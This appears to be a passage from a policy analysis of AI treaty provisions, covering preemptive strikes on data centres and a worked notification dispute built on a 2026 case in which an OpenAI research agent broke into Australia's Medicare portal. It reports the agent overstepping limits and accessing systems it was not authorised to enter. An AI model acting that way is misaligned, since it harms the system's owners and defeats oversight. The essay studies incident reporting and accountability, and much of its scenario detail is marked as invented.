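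Scher and colleagues defend the article mainly as a deterrent, because a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to benefit it might ignore sanctions but fear losing its data centres. They also argue that states will act when they feel threatened, whatever a treaty provides, so it is safer for the treaty to set out when they may act. They mention the Stuxnet computer virus, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the strikes on Iran in June 2025.

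These examples show that governments do such things, but not that doing so is lawful. The UN Charter allows self-defence when "an armed attack occurs", and some governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the draft would let a state strike before the training has started. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

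States that join have arguably agreed in advance to limited strikes on their territory, although lawyers dispute whether a government can give that kind of consent. Countries outside the agreement have given no consent, and two great powers can't remove those countries' rights under the UN Charter by signing a treaty with each other.

The safeguards also depend heavily on the attacking state, which decides whether its evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency. The Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it would have a seat on the Council and could probably block a finding against itself. China would have promised not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but it would surely argue that the bombing did not qualify as one.

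Deterrence might still work against a small country that had few ways to hit back. Between two nuclear powers, a mistaken strike could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent. The strike might also fail, because the company could have copied the weights to another site. Strikes may also have to be repeated. The 2025 attack on Iran did not end the dispute, and a new war began eight months later.

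Scher and colleagues are right that no clause would restrain a government convinced its survival was at stake. But the draft gives that government few options between waiting for the Council and attacking. A neutral panel that could order a 48-hour halt and send inspectors to confirm the chips were off would give it another option. The agreement could then drop its advance permission for force and leave that question to the Charter. If the responding state refused the halt, the complaining state would at least have a clear breach to show other governments before anyone considered a strike.

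## A notification dispute worked through

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the Australian government did not find out until September. The case is a good test of the procedures for settling disputes because the damage was small and the dates are unusually well documented.

### What happened in 2026

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave Parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that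 the agent had opened patients' records.

The breach happened between 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June. Most reports give the US date, 18 June. OpenAI discovered it around 11 August, while searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August.

At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the gap from breach to notice as 84 days, but that figure mixes the two countries' calendars. The gap was about 83 days in either country's time.

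Australia then added delays of its own. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox for tips about security flaws, and agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

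OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI was by then checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company had just told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

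The parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review, whose findings he did not publish. He promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose penalties, in legislation planned for 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation itself was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

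The length of the reporting period was still unclear in November. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that notify promptly can expect some protection from penalties, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### When would a 72-hour clock start?

Suppose that Australia and the United States had promised, before June 2026, to notify each other within 72 hours of learning that an AI agent from one country had entered the other country's government systems without permission. Suppose also that the US government sent no notice of its own. From here on, the agreement, the complaint and every date after 24 September are invented, and any numbers are illustrative unless they come from the events above.

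The 72-hour limit is modelled on new Australian laws that give firms that long to disclose an intrusion, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The imaginary clause specifically mentions unauthorised access, so the United States could not argue that the incident was too small to count. Without that wording, it might have tried, since Australia's own deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach "relatively minor".

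The clause does not specify who must learn of the incident. In the table, OpenAI's email is assumed to count as the American notice, and all dates are in Canberra time.

| What starts the clock | Date | Deadline | Was the email late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 22 June | Yes, by 80 days |
| OpenAI's staff identify the breach | 11 or 12 August | 14 or 15 August | Yes, by almost four weeks |
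| OpenAI finishes checking the facts | Depends on OpenAI's account | Three days later | Probably not |
| An American official learns of it | Depends on Washington's records | Three days later | Only if the official knew before 2:42 a.m. on 7 September |

The first reading is the weakest. The agent's logs recorded the intrusion as it happened, but no person had read them. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie points out that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold knowledge. He was discussing criminal law, but the point applies here too.

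The third reading would let the company control the deadline. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes everyone's time. But if the clock starts only once the company fully understands the incident, the company can take as long as it likes. European data protection regulators have dealt with the same problem by treating a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened, and letting it provide the details later.

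That leaves the company's knowledge or the government's. The United States would probably win on the wording alone. The promise concerns what a state learns, and a company's knowledge, like its conduct, does not automatically count as its government's. Australia would reply that this makes the promise nearly worthless, because a government could avoid every deadline by never asking its companies for reports. That is a good reason to write a better clause, but a panel might well decide that rewriting it was the governments' job.

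A better clause would set two deadlines. The company would have 24 hours to tell its own government, which would then have 48 hours to tell the other state. The World Health Organization's health regulations similarly give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent event and 24 more to report it. Applied to the real dates, the clause would have required OpenAI to tell Washington by 13 August and Washington to tell Canberra by 15 August. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the United States would still have been in breach for failing to make its company report.

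The drafters have to settle more than the deadline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven choices, including who reports to whom, whether near misses count, how the authorities enforce the duty to report and what happens after a report. The imaginary clause covers only some of these, so the two designs below have to cover the rest.

### Design A: a joint commission alone

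In the first design, officials from both governments meet in private, answer questions voluntarily and act only by agreement. Australia files its complaint on 24 September, which is day 0.

| Day | What the two sides file | Who sees it | Decision | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Australia asks when American officials learned of the breach and why they sent no notice | Both delegations | None | Choosing an agency to reply |
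| 14 | The United States replies that OpenAI had already told Australia, and that its own duty never arose | Both delegations | None | A few days of officials' time |
| 30 | Australia asks for OpenAI's August records and receives a one-page summary | Both delegations | None | Persuading OpenAI to write the summary |
| 60 | Each side submits its reading of "learning" | Both delegations and their capitals | They ask for authority to agree on new wording | Legal work |
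| 90 | The two sides publish a joint statement | The public | In future the company's knowledge starts the clock; nothing on the past | A new reporting rule for American companies |

This would be a decent result. The two governments disagree mainly about what one word means, and they can change that word. The United States admits nothing, and Australia gets earlier warnings from then on.

But the United States could have refused the new wording on day 60, leaving Australia with no further step to take. Australia also never learns when American officials knew. It has the August date only because OpenAI disclosed it, and a company questioned by a rival government might have disclosed less.

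### Design B: a panel, preserved logs and an expert

The second design keeps the commission as a first stage and adds a five-member panel of lawyers and technical specialists. It also requires the company to preserve the relevant records as soon as a complaint arrives. A confidential expert, approved by both governments in advance, reads those records and reports only short answers. The design also includes a written rule on what the panel may conclude if the responding state refuses to cooperate.

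| Day | What the two sides file | Who sees it | Decision | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Australia files OpenAI's email and the traces on its own server | Both governments and the panel's duty member | OpenAI must preserve the agent's logs and its messages about the breach | An encrypted copy, made within an hour |
| 1 | Nothing new | The duty member | The complaint identifies an incident, a date and a promise, so it can proceed | None |
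| 5 | The United States states when OpenAI and its own officials learned of the breach | Both governments and the panel | None | A search of government inboxes |
| 8 | The commission meets | Both delegations | No settlement, so the case goes to the panel | A day of talks |
| 10 | Both sides comment on the draft questions | Both governments and the panel | The panel settles four questions | Legal work |
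| 11–15 | OpenAI and the government open their records | The expert only | None | A guarded room and two engineers for five days |
| 16 | The expert files four short answers | Both governments and the panel | None | Australia learns the dates |
| 20 | Both sides argue about the meaning of "learning" | A hearing closed to the public | None | Legal work |
| 30 | The panel gives its ruling | The governments get the full text, the public a summary | Breach or no breach | If there was a breach, a full notice and a new reporting rule |

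The expert has four questions to answer: when an OpenAI employee first recorded the breach, when a federal official first received a report of it, whether any notice went through the incident channel, and whether anyone has altered the records since August. The expert can answer them without describing the model, its training or the test it was taking.

If an official had known before 7 September, the United States would be in breach under both the second and fourth readings. If no official had known, the panel would have to decide whether the company's knowledge or the government's counted, and Australia would probably lose. Design B gives Australia reliable dates and a quick answer, but it does not make up for the missing definition.

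If the United States refuses to let the expert in, the panel offers another safe method, such as having the expert read only the list of incoming reports, with everything but dates and senders blacked out. If the United States rejects that too without a good reason, the panel may infer that an official knew in time to send a notice. The panel can find a failure to notify if it is more likely than not, so a refusal that raised the chance of a breach from 20 to 69 per cent, as in the earlier calculation, would be enough.

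The panel has to keep its requests small. Information Age reported that in the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI disclosed the cost of its wider search for misbehaving agents, which covers around 50 petabytes of data. The search was using about 7,000 processors and costing more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, thirty days would cost more than $15 million. Storing 50 petabytes would add $1 million a month at an illustrative two cents per gigabyte. A company could reasonably object to spending that much over one missing email. Keeping a single agent's log and a month of messages about it would cost very little.

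### Three variants

**An honest mistake.** OpenAI tells Washington on 12 August, and the next day a duty officer sends a warning for Canberra to an address that Australia has closed. In Design A, the United States produces the message with its reply on day 14, and Australia drops the complaint. In Design B, the United States produces the message on day 5, and the commission closes the case on day 8 without calling the panel. Under either design, the two governments should add a rule that a warning counts only once the other side acknowledges it, and that the sender must telephone if it gets no acknowledgement within six hours. Such a mistake could easily happen, given that the real email went unread for a day and a half.

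In August OpenAI also discovers a second incident, in which an agent in the same test entered a hospital's booking system on 2 July, and it tells neither government. Under Design A, the commission almost certainly misses this incident, because it discusses only what the delegations raise and Australia cannot ask about a breach it has not noticed.

Design B could miss it too if the expert looked only at Medicare. The panel would need to ask a fifth question, whether any agent in the test had entered other Australian systems. Random checks would be an unreliable way to answer it. If 20 of the test's 10,000 runs had touched the hospital, a random sample of 300 would have only a 45 per cent chance of including one. The expert would do better to search all the logs for the addresses of Australian hospitals and agencies. This search and a second hearing might take until day 45.

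OpenAI would have had a reason to hide the incident only if reporting it would have harmed the company. The agreement could let a company add other incidents by day 5 without a penalty. Australia apparently plans to do something similar for prompt reports.

The panel would then face the same problem as before, because OpenAI hid the second breach from the US government as well. The United States would have broken its promise only if the company's knowledge counted as the government's. A charge that American officials had known and kept quiet would be much graver and would require a higher standard of proof.

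Suppose a state less friendly to the United States than Australia falsely claims that an unreleased American model attacked one of its ministries. It files forged server traces and asks for the model's logs. In Design A, the United States refuses and reveals no secrets. But nobody disproves the charge, and the accuser can keep repeating it in public.

In Design B, the duty member lets the complaint through because the traces look real. The expert compares the accounts and times in the traces with the company's records and reports that none match. On day 12 the panel dismisses the complaint and orders the accuser to pay the costs. The accuser has learned only that its forgery failed. It would do better to start with a real but trivial incident and ask many broad questions about it until it reached the yearly limit.

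However, the check on day 1 must not be too strict. Australia's systems had not detected the Medicare breach, so without OpenAI's email Australia would have had nothing to file. The duty member should also accept evidence from outside a state's own systems, such as a company's admission or a statement from an employee.

| Case | Design | Right result? | Days (illustrative) | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
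| Medicare dispute | A | Partly: a better rule, but no finding on the past | 90 | The United States can refuse the new wording |
| | B | Yes on the dates | 30 | The clause doesn't say whose knowledge counts |
| Honest mistake | A | Yes | 14 | Few problems, if both sides are calm |
| | B | Yes | 8 | OpenAI preserves records that nobody needs |
| Concealed second incident | A | No | No end date | Nobody knows to ask |
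| | B | Probably | 45 | Deleted or falsified logs, or questions that are too narrow |
| False accusation | A | Partly: the secrets are safe | No end date | Nobody clears the accused state |
| | B | Usually | 12 | A good forgery, or a real victim without evidence |

Design B works best when somebody is lying. Nobody seems to have lied in the Medicare case, and a better clause would have helped Australia more than a panel. If the agreement had said that the notification period starts when the company knows, Australia could have proved its complaint with two documents, OpenAI's August record and its September email. The commission could then have spent its first meeting on how to get the next warning sooner.
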